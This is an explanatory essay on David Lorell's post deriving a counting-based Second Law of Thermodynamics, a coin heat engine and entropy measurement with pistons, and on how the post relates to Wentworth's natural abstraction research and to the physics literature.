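# David Lorell's "Generalized Stat Mech: The Boltzmann Approach" and its place in natural abstraction research

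## What the post sets out to do

Statistical mechanics explains the bulk behavior of matter, such as the pressure of a gas or the flow of heat from a hot body to a cold one, in terms of the enormous number of atoms inside it. Physicists usually do this with probabilities, but in *Generalized Stat Mech: The Boltzmann Approach*, David Lorell rebuilds part of the subject by counting possibilities instead. He wrote the post with John Wentworth, his research partner in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It appeared on 12 April 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where much writing on AI safety is first published.

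Lorell proves a version of the Second Law of Thermodynamics, the rule that entropy never decreases, from three assumptions about how a system changes. Lorell then uses this law to derive the efficiency limit of a heat engine, with a toy engine that runs on coin flips as the example. Finally, Lorell shows how to measure entropy through experiments on pistons, using pressure and temperature readings and almost no knowledge of the atoms.

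Lorell starts from a common intuition that the tools of statistical mechanics should apply far beyond physics, and that we should be able to learn a lot from them about agency and intelligence. Lorell finds that attempts to use them elsewhere "tend to be pretty shallow and unsatisfying", but names none of these attempts, so the verdict is hard to check. The post aims to restate the theory without the parts that belong only to physics, and to list the assumptions that remain. Lorell credits the formulation "very roughly" to Clausius, Maxwell and Boltzmann, the nineteenth-century founders of the field, and disclaims historical accuracy. The post does not mention agency or intelligence again after the opening paragraph, and the rest of it is groundwork.

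### Counting microstates

A microstate is a complete low-level description of a system. For ten coins in a row, it specifies the face of every coin, in order, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 microstates. A macrostate is a summary of the microstate, such as the number of heads. The macrostate "three heads" fits (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120 microstates.

The Boltzmann entropy of a macrostate is the logarithm of that number. In Lorell's notation, with X for the possible microstates and Y for the macrostate,

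S(Y = y) = log N[X | Y = y],

where N counts the microstates compatible with the macrostate y. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and three heads in ten coins have an entropy of log₂ 120, about 6.9 bits. Zero heads fit only one arrangement and have an entropy of zero. Five heads fit 252 arrangements, about 8.0 bits, the most that any number of heads can reach. The logarithm is there for convenience: two separate rows of ten coins, each with three heads, have 120 × 120 = 14,400 joint arrangements, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, 6.9 + 6.9 bits.

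For a gas, the microstate is the position and velocity of every molecule, and the macrostate might be pressure, volume and temperature. Lorell gives a longer list of things a macrostate could include, such as flow patterns and the motion of the whole body.

Entropy in this sense is a property of the macrostate, so it depends on what the summary includes. If the summary includes the face of the first coin as well as the number of heads, "three heads, the first coin among them" fits only 36 arrangements, about 5.2 bits. The entropy is lower only because the summary is more detailed. The definition doesn't determine which summary to use. Lorell takes the division into microstates and macrostates as given and asks what follows once a macrostate meets certain conditions.

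### The entropy that Lorell leaves out

Many readers will have met a different formula. The Gibbs–Shannon entropy belongs to a probability distribution over microstates, and it is the average of −log P(x):

H = −Σ P(x) log P(x).

If all 120 arrangements of three heads are equally probable, each has probability 1/120, and the Gibbs–Shannon entropy is log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits, the same as the Boltzmann entropy. The two differ when the probabilities are unequal. If one arrangement has probability one half and the other 119 share the remaining half equally, the Gibbs–Shannon entropy falls to about 4.4 bits, but the Boltzmann entropy stays at 6.9 because the macrostate "three heads" still contains 120 arrangements.

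The two quantities belong to different traditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* sorts most approaches to the field into three groups: Boltzmannian, Gibbsian, and one built around the Boltzmann equation. It calls the first label somewhat unfortunate because Boltzmann contributed to many theoretical positions. Lorell's "Boltzmann approach" refers only to the counting tradition.

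*Generalized Stat Mech* aims to show how much of thermodynamics follows before bringing in statistics, which is a surprising amount, though not all. This aim came up in the comments, where a reader asked whether the post defined entropy as the logarithm of a count of microstates for simplicity or because the authors saw the definition differently. The reader had always taken the Gibbs–Shannon formula, which uses probabilities, as the exact definition, and the logarithm of a count as the special case in which every microstate is equally probable, a case "rarely exactly true but often a good approximation". The authors' side agreed that the Gibbs–Shannon formula is the "real" definition and explained the aim.

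Nobody in the exchange disputes which entropy is more general. If they disagree, it is about what the more restricted one is useful for, and calling it a "special case" slightly understates its value. One can count 120 arrangements without assuming that they are equally probable. Whatever probabilities one assigns to the microstates that fit a macrostate, their Gibbs–Shannon entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of those microstates. A law about counts is therefore a law about the greatest uncertainty that a macrostate leaves open, and it holds even when people disagree about the probabilities.

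Counting alone limits what the post can conclude. Lorell's example is a gas that sits in one half of a container until someone opens a valve to the other half. Counting can rule out a fall in entropy, but predicting where the gas will settle requires the claim that entropy will rise to its maximum, and that claim needs statistical assumptions.

Another commenter made a more basic objection, to the picture of a system that has a macrostate while "secretly being in a certain microstate". The commenter held that the two are different things and that preparing a system in a microstate takes far more effort. The objection does not apply to the coins, since each plainly has a face whether or not anyone looks. The commenter was thinking of quantum energy states, where that is less clear, and Lorell's essay does not discuss quantum mechanics.

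### The heat engine posts

Wentworth built the coin engine before Lorell's post, in *Generalized Heat Engine*, which opens with the same aim of using thermodynamic tools outside physics. Wentworth notes there that much of statistical mechanics is simply information theory and already applies well in other fields. Other parts are harder to transfer, and it is unclear, for example, what would count as a refrigerator or as "work" in a problem with no heat.

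Wentworth replaced atoms with biased coins and energy with the number of heads, and required the machine's designer to fix its workings in advance, without looking at the coins. The designer of a refrigerator is in the same position, because they cannot know where the atoms will be when somebody first plugs it in. Such a designer can move uncertainty around but cannot reduce the total. Wentworth preferred this viewpoint partly because it carries over easily to the design of AIs that have to act in an environment their designers cannot observe. A follow-up post dealt with efficiency and temperature.

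*Generalized Heat Engine* also mentions, in parentheses, another way to explain why observation does not reduce microscopic uncertainty, which is to choose macroscopic variables whose future values one can predict with certainty. Wentworth set that option aside, but Lorell makes it one of the three assumptions behind the Second Law.

Lorell calls the engine section a "rehash". The main change is that Lorell counts arrangements, whereas Wentworth worked with probabilities and treated the engine as a data compression problem. This makes little difference for large systems. For example, a thousand independent coins, each with a 0.2 chance of heads, have a Gibbs–Shannon entropy of about 722 bits. The base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to get exactly 200 heads is about 717. The difference per coin approaches zero as the number of coins grows.

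An exchange in the comments on the older post helps explain why an essay aimed at understanding intelligence is mostly about pistons and tanks. A reader asked what the requirement of reversibility was for. Wentworth answered that it served to reproduce classical thermodynamics, as a test of the setup "before moving on to more general applications".

*Generalized Heat Engine* is part of the LessWrong sequence "From Atoms To Agents". It follows *Why Are Maximum Entropy Distributions So Ubiquitous?* by Wentworth (2023, posting as johnswentworth), which uses the probabilistic approach that Lorell avoids. Wentworth argues that small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow until they wipe out everything one knew about its rough state, except for quantities that the dynamics conserve, such as energy. Any forecaster who starts with a little uncertainty therefore ends up with nearly the same probability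 distribution, "even a smart alien or a superintelligence". This makes the physics of gases part of an argument about what different minds will have in common.

### The research programme behind it

That question is the centre of Wentworth and Lorell's joint work. Wentworth calls the main conjecture the natural abstraction hypothesis, and *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* states it in two parts. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than the full description of the system. The second is that a wide variety of minds will come to use roughly the same small summaries as their concepts. When *The Plan − 2023 Version* was published, natural abstraction had been the main focus of the research for several years.

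One argument for the hypothesis comes from language. Wentworth (2024), in *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, considers a child who learns the word "dog". A one-megabyte picture has eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible pictures, and a rule that sorts dogs from everything else must classify each one. Learning an arbitrary rule would take about as many labelled examples as there are pictures, but people need something like one to five. Nearly all the learning must therefore happen before anyone says the word, as the learner notices patterns in the world, and other people must have noticed the same patterns although they have met different dogs. This is a good argument about humans, but it is weaker for aliens or machines, whose senses and purposes might lead them to notice other patterns.

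Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, add evidence from machines, including a finding that modern neural networks largely converge on common internal representations. They grant that none of this evidence amounts to a guarantee, so they look for conditions that would provide one. They consider two agents who make identical predictions about some part of the world but explain it with different hidden variables, and ask when the first agent can be sure that its variable is recoverable from whatever the second one uses. They call a variable that meets the conditions a natural latent, where "latent" means a variable that is in a model but not directly observed. Their "canonical example" is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Widely separated chunks of the gas share one temperature, and a model whose hidden variables fully account for the connection between those chunks must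 contain that temperature in some form.

*Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a dialogue that grew out of a grant application, uses the same gas as "a standard example". In it, Wentworth also explains the theory's purpose. If certain concepts can be translated between minds, researchers could look for them inside an AI system, state a goal in terms of them, direct the system's internal search at that goal, and carry the goal over to more powerful successors.

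Lorell's essay never uses the terms "natural abstraction" or "natural latent", and it is not presented as a contribution to that theory. The evidence connecting them is circumstantial. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* came out on 20 March 2024, twenty-three days before Lorell's essay, and also uses gases in pistons as examples. The essay and natural abstraction research also share an interest in agency. The 2022 AXRP podcast episode *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* introduced Wentworth's plan as understanding agency through natural abstractions. Lorell's essay takes macrostates as given, which leaves open where good macrostates come from, a question close to the subject of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Since the same two people worked on both posts within a month, it would be odd if the subjects were unrelated.

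### The sequence that stopped

"Generalized Stat Mech: The Boltzmann Approach" was drafted as the first part of a series on "generalized statistical mechanics", but by publication its introduction warned that the rest "may or may not ever be written". The body expresses less doubt about the later posts, perhaps because it is older. It leaves to "later posts" the question of which version of the Second Law holds in practice, given that nobody has built a perpetual motion machine, and says that those posts will introduce other formulations of statistical mechanics. The summary asks readers to remember the method for measuring entropy "for some upcoming posts" and suggests that it may be the most useful of the results for further applications in probability.

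Ten days later, on 22 April 2024, Bostock, another LessWrong writer, began a series on the same subject with *Forget Everything (Statistical Mechanics Part 1)*. Bostock starts from information theory and treats the expansion of a gas as a loss of knowledge about where its particles are, so the series begins with the probabilities that Lorell had left aside. Bostock had not seen Lorell's essay and, when told of it, wondered in the comments what a second treatment could add. Wentworth replied that he and Lorell had written only one post and were not working on more, hoped that nobody was waiting for the rest, and urged Bostock to go ahead.

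Lorell's essay opens with an application to agency and intelligence but leaves it for later instalments, and none by Lorell or Wentworth seems to have appeared. Wentworth returned to the main line of research on 10 May 2024 with *Why Care About Natural Latents?* *The Plan − 2024 Update* describes a turn from theory to practice, through a product whose users' reactions would show how well the theory worked. *The Plan − 2025 Update* reports some continued work on natural latents but a main focus on finding the "next foothold", the next piece of mathematics that a theory of abstraction would need.

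## The Second Law derived by counting

A count of microstates gives the entropy of a system at one moment. To get a law about how entropy changes, *Generalized Stat Mech* adds three assumptions:

- Evolution is reversible: x(t) = f_t(x(t−1)) for some invertible function f_t, so no two microstates lead to the same later microstate.
- The macrostate is a function of the microstate: y(t) = g_t(x(t)), so one arrangement of coins cannot have two different numbers of heads.
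- Macrostates evolve deterministically: y(t) = F_t(y(t−1)), so the present macrostate fixes the next one.

Lorell proves the theorem with a diagram of arrows, but the proof is shorter in terms of sets. Let A be the set of microstates compatible with the present macrostate y(t), and B the set compatible with the next macrostate y(t+1). By macroscopic determinism, every microstate in A evolves into a member of B. By reversibility, different members of A evolve into different members of B. So B has at least as many members as A, and

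log N[X(t+1) | Y(t+1) = y(t+1)] ≥ log N[X(t) | Y(t) = y(t)].

The entropy rises if B also contains microstates that came from some other macrostate. For example, two coins have four microstates, HH, HT, TH and TT. If a display shows the face of the first coin, each reading fits two microstates and has an entropy of one bit. If the second coin then turns over while the display goes blank, "heads" and "tails" merge into the macrostate "blank", which fits all four microstates and has an entropy of two bits. Turning over the coin is reversible, and the whole rise in entropy comes from the change in the display.

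### How general the theorem is

The argument does not require the system to be near equilibrium or to be ergodic, which roughly means that it would eventually visit all the states open to it. Energy need not stay constant, and the microstates need not be equally probable. Lorell adds that the microstates need not be the same kind of object from one moment to the next, and imagines a vector of 40 real numbers that becomes five integers and then the color of a crayon. This example goes too far, because there are more such vectors than lists of five integers, and far more lists than crayon colors. Unless nearly all the vectors were impossible to begin with, many microstates would have to evolve into the same one.

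A deeper problem with real numbers is that they make comparing counts useless. A gas molecule can be in infinitely many positions, so every macrostate of a classical gas contains infinitely many microstates. Physicists instead compare volumes in the space of positions and momenta, but reversibility alone does not preserve volume. For example, a puck could lose half its speed every second while an instrument shows only whether the speed is between 8 and 16 meters per second, between 4 and 8, between 2 and 4, and so on. All three assumptions would hold, but the range of possible speeds would halve every second, and its logarithm would fall by one bit each time.

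The dynamics must therefore preserve volume as well. Liouville's theorem guarantees this for systems that obey Hamilton's equations, the standard equations of frictionless mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a "blob" of states in such a system can change shape but not volume. Lorell notes that his derivation of the Second Law does not need a Hamiltonian. This is true for coins, but for a classical gas the derivation needs either a Hamiltonian or some other reason for volumes to stay the same.

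Finite systems have a different limitation. Suppose a system has finitely many microstates, the definition of its macrostate never changes, and every macrostate determines the next. Reversible evolution only shuffles the microstates, so each one has a predecessor. The macrostate containing that predecessor leads to the macrostate containing the original microstate, so every macrostate has a predecessor too. A function from a finite set to itself that reaches every member cannot send two members to the same place. Macrostates therefore never merge, and the entropy never changes.

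In *H-Theorems from Autonomous Equations*, De Roeck, Maes and Netočný prove the same result for continuous systems whose total volume is finite and whose macrostates one can list. Entropy can strictly increase only if the later description is coarser (as with the blank display), the supply of states is unlimited, or determinism holds only from some macrostates. One commenter on Lorell's post noted that if the macrostate of an isolated system is just its energy, the macrostate never changes and "no second law comes out".

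In an ordinary gas, determinism holds only from some macrostates. Josef Loschmidt pointed out in 1876, in an objection to Boltzmann, that after a gas has spread from one half of a box to the whole, reversing the velocity of every molecule would make it gather in that half again. The macrostate "evenly spread" therefore contains some microstates from which the gas will gather in one half, but they are extraordinarily rare. For 10²⁰ particles, De Roeck and colleagues give e^(−10²⁰) as a reasonable ratio between the volumes of two such macrostates.

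They solve this by relaxing determinism, requiring only that the share of microstates obeying the macroscopic rule does not shrink exponentially as the number of particles grows. They prove that the entropy per particle then cannot fall in the limit of infinitely many particles. Lorell concedes that determinism will hold only approximately in practice, and expects handling the approximation to require statistics.

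### One step and many steps

The proof that B is at least as large as A works under a weaker assumption than Lorell's. Every microstate in A must lead to y(t+1), but other macrostates don't need predictable futures. Under this weaker assumption, even a finite system with a fixed description can gain entropy, because a macrostate of two microstates can move into a macrostate of three.

The physicist Jaynes gave essentially this argument in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965). He considered an experimenter who sets a few macroscopic quantities and then lets a process run. The microstate is different on every trial, but it always starts in a region of volume W₀, and by Liouville's theorem that region keeps its volume as it evolves. For the experiment to end with the same readings every time, the microstates compatible with those readings must include the whole evolved region, so their volume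 is at least W₀. Jaynes concluded that the Second Law is a special case of a restriction on all reproducible processes, in or out of equilibrium.

Entropy can fall between steps even when the starting macrostate determines every later one. Suppose a system starts in a macrostate of two microstates. Both move into a macrostate of three, then into another macrostate of two, so the entropy goes from 1 bit to 1.6 and back to 1. The third microstate in the middle macrostate goes somewhere else, so the middle macrostate alone does not determine the next one. Determinism from the starting macrostate guarantees only that entropy never falls below its starting value. For entropy never to fall at any step, each macrostate must determine the next one for all its microstates, including those the system could not have reached from its starting macrostate.

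Something similar happens in Erwin Hahn's 1950 spin-echo experiment, which Robertson describes in *The demons haunting thermodynamics* (2021). Atomic spins that have drifted out of step look disordered, but a radio pulse returns them to their earlier state. Spins that had always been disordered would not respond this way. Jaynes saw the experiment as a gross violation of any Second Law that does not specify the system's past, so he required the process to start from complete thermal equilibrium. De Roeck and colleagues give a simpler example, a pendulum whose swings die down. Its starting position can determine all its later positions, but an entropy that depends on position alone rises and falls as the pendulum swings. If the macrostate also includes velocity, the entropy no longer falls.

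The core of Lorell's proof is therefore not new. De Roeck and colleagues credit Jaynes's article with the first clear statement of it, and Goldstein and Lebowitz, in *On the (Boltzmann) Entropy of Nonequilibrium Systems*, show that entropy does not decrease for any macroscopic variables that follow a deterministic law of their own. *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) still presents it as the general argument. Lorell's contribution is mainly to make the argument independent of mechanics. It uses counts instead of volumes, so it applies to coins or computer memories, and the definition of the macrostate can change along the way. The post also states macroscopic determinism as a separate assumption, which makes it easier to check whether the theorem applies in a new field.

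Reversibility is a stronger assumption than it looks, though Lorell calls it "pretty cheap" from a physicist's point of view. *On Jaynes's Unbelievably Short Proof of the Second Law* (2022) examines another proof in Jaynes's article, which uses the Gibbs–Shannon entropy. It rejects the published criticisms of that proof, but finds the quantum version of reversibility too strong an assumption for someone with Jaynes's view of entropy.

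### The direction of time

A commenter on *Generalized Stat Mech* objected that Boltzmann's derivation of the Second Law "proves too much", because an analogous argument shows that entropy also rises towards the past. Entropy would then be at its lowest now, and our memories of a more orderly past would be false. The usual remedy is the Past Hypothesis, an extra assumption that the universe began with very low entropy. The commenter considered this ad hoc and hard to support with evidence, since all our records of the past would be misleading if it were false.

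Another commenter replied that Lorell's assumptions are not symmetric in time, because the present macrostate determines the next one but not necessarily the previous one. According to a further comment, entropy rises exactly when several macrostates lead to the one that occurs.

This reply is correct about the theorem, but it means Lorell assumes the direction of time rather than deriving it. In a finite system with a fixed description and full determinism, macrostates never merge, so one can work out the past from the present as easily as the future, and entropy stays constant in both directions. A direction appears only if one assumes that macrostates determine their successors but not their predecessors. Someone who assumed the opposite could use the same counting argument to prove that entropy never rises.

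The objection is stronger against the weaker assumption, that determinism holds from the starting macrostate only. Take a gas at rest in the left half of an open box, and suppose that nearly all its microstates lead to a gas that has begun to spread. Reversing every velocity in one of these microstates gives another microstate in the same macrostate, since the gas is still at rest. Each microstate's past is the future of its reversed version, played backwards. So nearly all the microstates also came from a gas that was more spread out a moment ago. We reject that conclusion because we know that a closed valve was holding the gas in place, which we can't learn by counting its present microstates.

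### Roulette wheels and demons

Macroscopic determinism fails whenever microscopic details determine a macroscopic outcome. Lorell's examples include a roulette wheel and a Geiger counter, which turns the decay of a single atom into an audible click. Lorell explains that a deterministic rule cannot add information, so as long as each macrostate follows from the one before, the macrostate can only lose information about the microstate. A measurement adds information, so the number of microstates compatible with the macrostate can fall.

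Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment from 1867, exploits this loophole. The demon watches the molecules in a divided box and opens a trapdoor only for the fast ones, so that one side heats up and the other cools down. An engine could then run on the temperature difference. Robertson describes an experiment of this kind from 2010, in which Masaki Sano's group in Tokyo tracked a particle that tended to drift down a "spiral staircase" made with a tilted optical lattice. Whenever the particle moved up, the experimenters changed the voltage to trap it there, so it gradually climbed.

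Many physicists think that such devices obey the Second Law because of Landauer's principle. A demon that works in cycles has to reset its memory, and each bit it resets raises entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The counting theorem explains this increase. Suppose a memory reads 0 or 1, each reading is compatible with N microstates of the memory and its surroundings, and a reset always ends with the reading 0. The final macrostate must contain at least 2N microstates to accommodate both starting readings, so the entropy rises by at least one bit. Whether this is the whole explanation remains disputed. Charles Bennett argued in 1982 that the demon can measure without raising entropy and must raise it only when it erases, but *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) reports critics who deny that measurement can leave entropy unchanged.

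Lorell states Landauer's principle differently, as a replacement for macroscopic determinism: the number of possible macrostates cannot increase over time. Lorell then gives crystals forming in a solution as a counterexample. Each crystal has a lattice that points in some direction, and these directions are new macroscopic facts, so the number of possible macrostates grows.

The replacement has a second weakness, which Lorell does not mention. It doesn't prevent entropy from falling in individual cases. Suppose four microstates are divided into a macrostate of three and a macrostate of one, and the dynamics swap the lone microstate with one of the three. The number of macrostates stays at two, but a system that moves from the larger macrostate to the smaller one loses 1.6 bits of entropy.

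### An inequality that allows for chance

Lorell put off the question of which Second Law holds in practice. A few lines of probability give a good candidate. Suppose that the system starts in the macrostate y₀, with all N(y₀) compatible microstates equally probable. Keep reversibility, let the macrostate still be a function of the microstate, and drop determinism. If the system has probability p(y) of being in macrostate y at time t, then p(y)N(y₀) of the original microstates have ended up there. They are all still different, so

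N(y) ≥ p(y) N(y₀).

Taking logarithms and averaging over the possible macrostates gives

E[log N(Y_t)] ≥ log N(y₀) − H(Y_t),

where H(Y_t) is the Gibbs–Shannon entropy of the macrostate, that is, the uncertainty about which macrostate will occur. With macroscopic determinism this uncertainty is zero, and Lorell's theorem comes back.

A roulette wheel with 37 pockets has an H of at most log₂ 37, so a spin can lower the expected entropy by at most about 5.2 bits. Nobody would notice a decrease that small, because a hundredth of a joule of frictional heat at room temperature adds more than 10¹⁸ bits.

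The bound also makes sense of Landauer's idea. If a scoreboard keeps every result, a hundred spins can lower the expected entropy by up to 521 bits, but if it shows only the latest number, the limit stays at 5.2 bits however long the game goes on. Likewise, a demon with a fixed amount of memory cannot keep lowering the expected entropy forever. Crystals are no longer a counterexample, since they only loosen the bound, by at most 20 bits per crystal if an instrument can distinguish a million lattice orientations. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) gives a corresponding law for work, in which the information from a measurement limits the extra work one can extract.

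Before averaging, the inequality implies that the probability of reaching a given macrostate whose entropy is b bits lower is at most 2^(−b). O'Connor explains this bound in *Jaynes on Entropy* and repeats Jaynes's example that the chance of getting one microcalorie more out of a heat engine at room temperature than the Second Law allows is less than e^(−10¹⁵). For one zeptojoule (10⁻²¹ joules), the bound is 79 percent, so it is a weak constraint at that scale.

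All this depends on equal starting probabilities, an assumption Lorell managed to avoid. If they are unequal, the Gibbs–Shannon entropy of the starting distribution has to replace log N(y₀), which weakens the bound. For someone who already knows the exact microstate, that entropy is zero and the inequality rules out nothing.

Moving H(Y_t) to the left-hand side gives the uncertainty about the macrostate plus the average Boltzmann entropy, a sum that physicists call observational entropy. In an idealized frictionless spin of a fair wheel, the average Boltzmann entropy falls by 5.2 bits and the uncertainty about the result rises by the same amount, so the total doesn't change. Schindler, Strasberg and colleagues (2025), in *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles*, describe the same exchange in quantum systems, where a fall in the Boltzmann term can be offset by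 a rise in the uncertainty about the macrostate.

The repaired inequality is a simple case of a known theorem. In *First and Second Law of Quantum Thermodynamics*, Strasberg and Winter (2020) prove that observational entropy cannot fall below its starting value if the initial probabilities are uniform within each macrostate, even if the macrostate definitions change over time. They trace the classical proof to Gibbs. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility from Inaccessible Endogenous Quantum Histories* (2026) treats the result as established background.

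In 1965 Jaynes dismissed attempts to base the Second Law on coarse-graining, the grouping of microstates into cells, because the change in entropy then reflects the choice of cells and not the physics. The blank display illustrates his concern. His objection is a fair warning against interpreting every rise in observational entropy as heat, but it does not affect the inequality itself.

In *On the generic increase of observational entropy in isolated systems*, Nagasawa, Kato and colleagues (2024) show that if a quantum system evolves at random and the macrostates are coarse enough, its observational entropy almost certainly ends up close to the maximum, whatever state it started in. In their example of 128 qubits, the maximum is 128 bits, and the probability of ending at 124 bits or less is below 2⁴⁰ × e^(−2⁴⁴). The approach to equilibrium here comes from assuming that the dynamics are random.

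## Two uses of the theorem: a heat engine and a way to measure entropy

In *Generalized Stat Mech*, Lorell first applies the theorem to a heat engine made of coins instead of atoms. The engine has three pools of coins, and each coin shows 1 or 0. The hot and cold pools hold n coins each, with 20 percent showing 1 in the hot pool and 10 percent in the cold pool. A meter on each pool shows how many 1s it contains, and the three readings together are the macrostate. The work pool starts with only 0s and fills with 1s in a fixed order, so each reading of its meter corresponds to exactly one arrangement of its coins.

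The total number of 1s never changes, so it corresponds to energy. Work is energy in an orderly, usable form, such as that of a raised weight, and here it corresponds to a 1 in a known place. The engine is meant to raise the reading on the work pool.

### Why one pool is not enough

Suppose each pool has 1,000 coins, and a machine is meant to move a single 1 from the hot pool to the work pool. The hot pool would go from 200 1s to 199, which would reduce its number of possible arrangements to 200/801 of the original. The work pool has one possible arrangement before and one after, so the number for the whole system would fall to about a quarter, a loss of about 2 bits. The theorem rules this out for any machine that meets its assumptions. This corresponds to Kelvin's rule that no process can do work merely by cooling a single body.

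Wentworth's original argument reaches the same conclusion through data compression. An ideal code could pack the 722 bits in a thousand hot coins into 722 coins and leave 278 free to become work. But well-compressed data looks like fair coin flips, so about 361 of the 722 coins would have to be 1s, and the pool has only 200.

### Two pools

A cold pool changes the result because adding a 1 multiplies the number of arrangements by a larger factor when the pool has few 1s. In a large pool where a fraction p of the coins show 1, that factor is (1 − p)/p. For the cold pool it is 9, a gain of log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Removing a 1 from the hot pool divides its number of arrangements by 4, a loss of log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

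Each 1 that moves from hot to cold therefore raises total entropy by 1.17 bits, and each 1 that moves from hot to work lowers it by 2 bits. For every 1 that becomes work, the engine must send 2/1.17 = 1.71 to the cold pool. Of every 2.71 that leave the hot pool, one becomes work, so the efficiency is 1/2.71, or 0.37.

The exact counts for n = 1,000 agree. Moving three 1s out of the hot pool, two to the cold pool and one to the work pool, multiplies the number of arrangements by 1.20. Moving only two, one to each of the other pools, multiplies it by 0.55, so the theorem allows the first move but not the second. Lorell imagines a dial that sets how many 1s go to the cold pool before one goes to work. The lowest whole-number setting that works is two, which gives an efficiency of one third. A machine with very large pools could get closer to the limit by sending twelve 1s to the cold pool for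 every seven to work, an efficiency of 0.368.

Lorell reaches the right limit, but the derivation contains slips that could confuse anyone who checks it. Lorell once adds the two pools' counts of arrangements instead of multiplying them, and also explains the engine by comparing differences between counts instead of ratios. If differences were what mattered, the engine could never run, because with 1,000 coins in each pool, the hot pool loses about 10⁷⁵ times as many arrangements as the cold pool gains. Finally, Lorell describes 1/(m+1) as the work obtained for each 1 moved to the cold pool, where m is the number of 1s sent to the cold pool per 1 of work. It is actually the work for each 1 removed from the hot pool. The work for each 1 moved to the cold pool is 1/m, or 0.58.

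### Which moves the machine can make

A reader of Lorell's post asked whether the engine picks a random coin from the hot or cold pool without seeing it, or a known coin from the work pool, and carries it to another pool. Wentworth's rules are broader and let the designer choose any transformation of all the coins together, provided that it is reversible, keeps the number of 1s the same, and does not depend on looking at the coins first.

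In one of Wentworth's examples, the machine swaps two hot coins if a certain cold coin shows 0 and leaves them alone if it shows 1. Repeating the operation undoes it. So the machine can respond to a coin while it runs, but it must keep any record in the coins too.

These rules also show that the engine can reach the limit, which the theorem alone does not guarantee. In the allowed case above, there are 1.20 times as many final arrangements as initial ones. A table can therefore assign a different final arrangement to each initial one, and it can be extended to a reversible operation on every arrangement with 300 1s. The table would have more than 10³⁵⁵ rows, so this proves that a machine exists but doesn't show how to build it. The engine needs the cold pool to store information. When a 1 moves from an unknown place in the hot pool to a known place in the work pool, a reversible operation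 must preserve the information about where it came from, and the cold pool has room for it.

### Temperature as an exchange rate

In a follow-up post, Wentworth interpreted the 2 bits and 3.17 bits as prices. Each is the rate at which a pool exchanges 1s for entropy, and its inverse is the pool's temperature:

1/T = log₂((1 − p)/p).

The hot pool has a temperature of 0.5 and the cold pool 0.315, so 1 − T_C/T_H = 0.37. This is the formula for the efficiency limit that Sadi Carnot's work on steam engines led to. The definition of temperature is also the usual one in physics, where 1/T is the entropy a body gains per unit of added energy. Mathematically, 1/T is a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the best attainable value of a quantity improves when one loosens a constraint slightly. Here the quantity is entropy and the constraint is the number of 1s.

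Wentworth compared the engine to a trader who profits from a price difference between two markets. The profit disappears when the prices match, so thermal equilibrium corresponds to market equilibrium. Wentworth noted that the analogy is limited because the entropies of two pools add up, but one cannot always add the utilities of two people.

If more than half the coins in a pool show 1, removing a 1 increases the pool's entropy. An engine could extract work from that pool alone until only half the coins showed 1. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced a physical system of this kind in 1951 with the nuclear spins in a crystal, although Wentworth expected such a system to be highly unstable.

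The efficiency of 0.37 applies only while the pools are so large that their temperatures hardly change. In his first post, Wentworth calculated how much work one could extract by running two pools of n coins until no more was possible. He found about 0.011n, or 3.7 percent of all the 1s (3.5 percent without intermediate rounding). The answer is similar with Lorell's separate work tank. For pools of 1,000 coins, the hot pool falls from 200 1s to about 144. Of the 56 that leave, 44 or 45 go to the cold pool and 11 become work. The overall efficiency is only 20 percent because the temperature difference shrinks to zero as the engine runs.

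Carnot's formula still gives an upper limit for such finite pools if T_H and T_C are the starting temperatures. Lieb and Yngvason (1997), in *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, also derive the limit for finite heat reservoirs, but they use the final temperatures. That cannot be right, because the coin pools end at equal temperatures and the formula would then allow no work.

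Wentworth saw two obstacles to using the engine outside physics. First, actions elsewhere need not be reversible, so one would have to separate the steps that reduce the number of possibilities from those that only move uncertainty around. Second, the engine collects a resource, which in most problems is at best a step towards the goal. Wentworth thought both could be overcome but gave no worked example.

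### Equal-entropy curves from a bouncing piston

In Lorell's second application, an experimenter observes which processes happen and infers the counts from them, whereas an engine designer starts with the counts and works out which processes are possible.

If a weight attached to an insulated piston of air is pulled slightly past its resting point and released, it bounces as if on a spring. If friction is low, which one can test by watching the height of the bounces, the air keeps returning to the same pressure and temperature. The air's entropy cannot fall at any step, so it cannot rise either, because it would have to fall again for the air to return to its starting state. All the macrostates in the cycle therefore have the same number of microstates.

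This assumes that the relation between microstates and macrostates stays the same throughout. As with the pendulum, the macrostate must also include the weight's velocity, because the air has the same pressure on the way up as on the way down.

Each experiment traces a curve of equal entropy on a graph of pressure against temperature, and repeating it from different starting points fills the graph with such curves. For an ideal gas of single atoms, a good model of helium, T × V^(2/3) is constant along each curve, where T is the absolute temperature and V is the volume, so squeezing the gas into an eighth of its volume quadruples its absolute temperature.

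The result gives the curves of constant entropy but not the value of the entropy on each one. Stirring the gas moves it to a curve of higher entropy, which shows the order of the curves but not how much their entropies differ. Lieb and Yngvason note that physicists call any continuous function with these level curves an "empirical entropy", and there are infinitely many such functions.

### Comparing the curves

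To put numbers on the curves, Lorell connects three identical pistons so that when the bottom one expands, the two on top compress by the same amount. If the gases interact only through their macrostates, their counts multiply. The two upper gases are always in the same macrostate, so when the whole device bounces,

N₁ × N₂² = constant,

where N₁ is the count for the lower gas and N₂ the count for each upper one. Lorell concludes that this relates one curve to another "with twice the entropy", in effect, and that other numbers of pistons give other ratios. The entropy function would then be known except for its unit.

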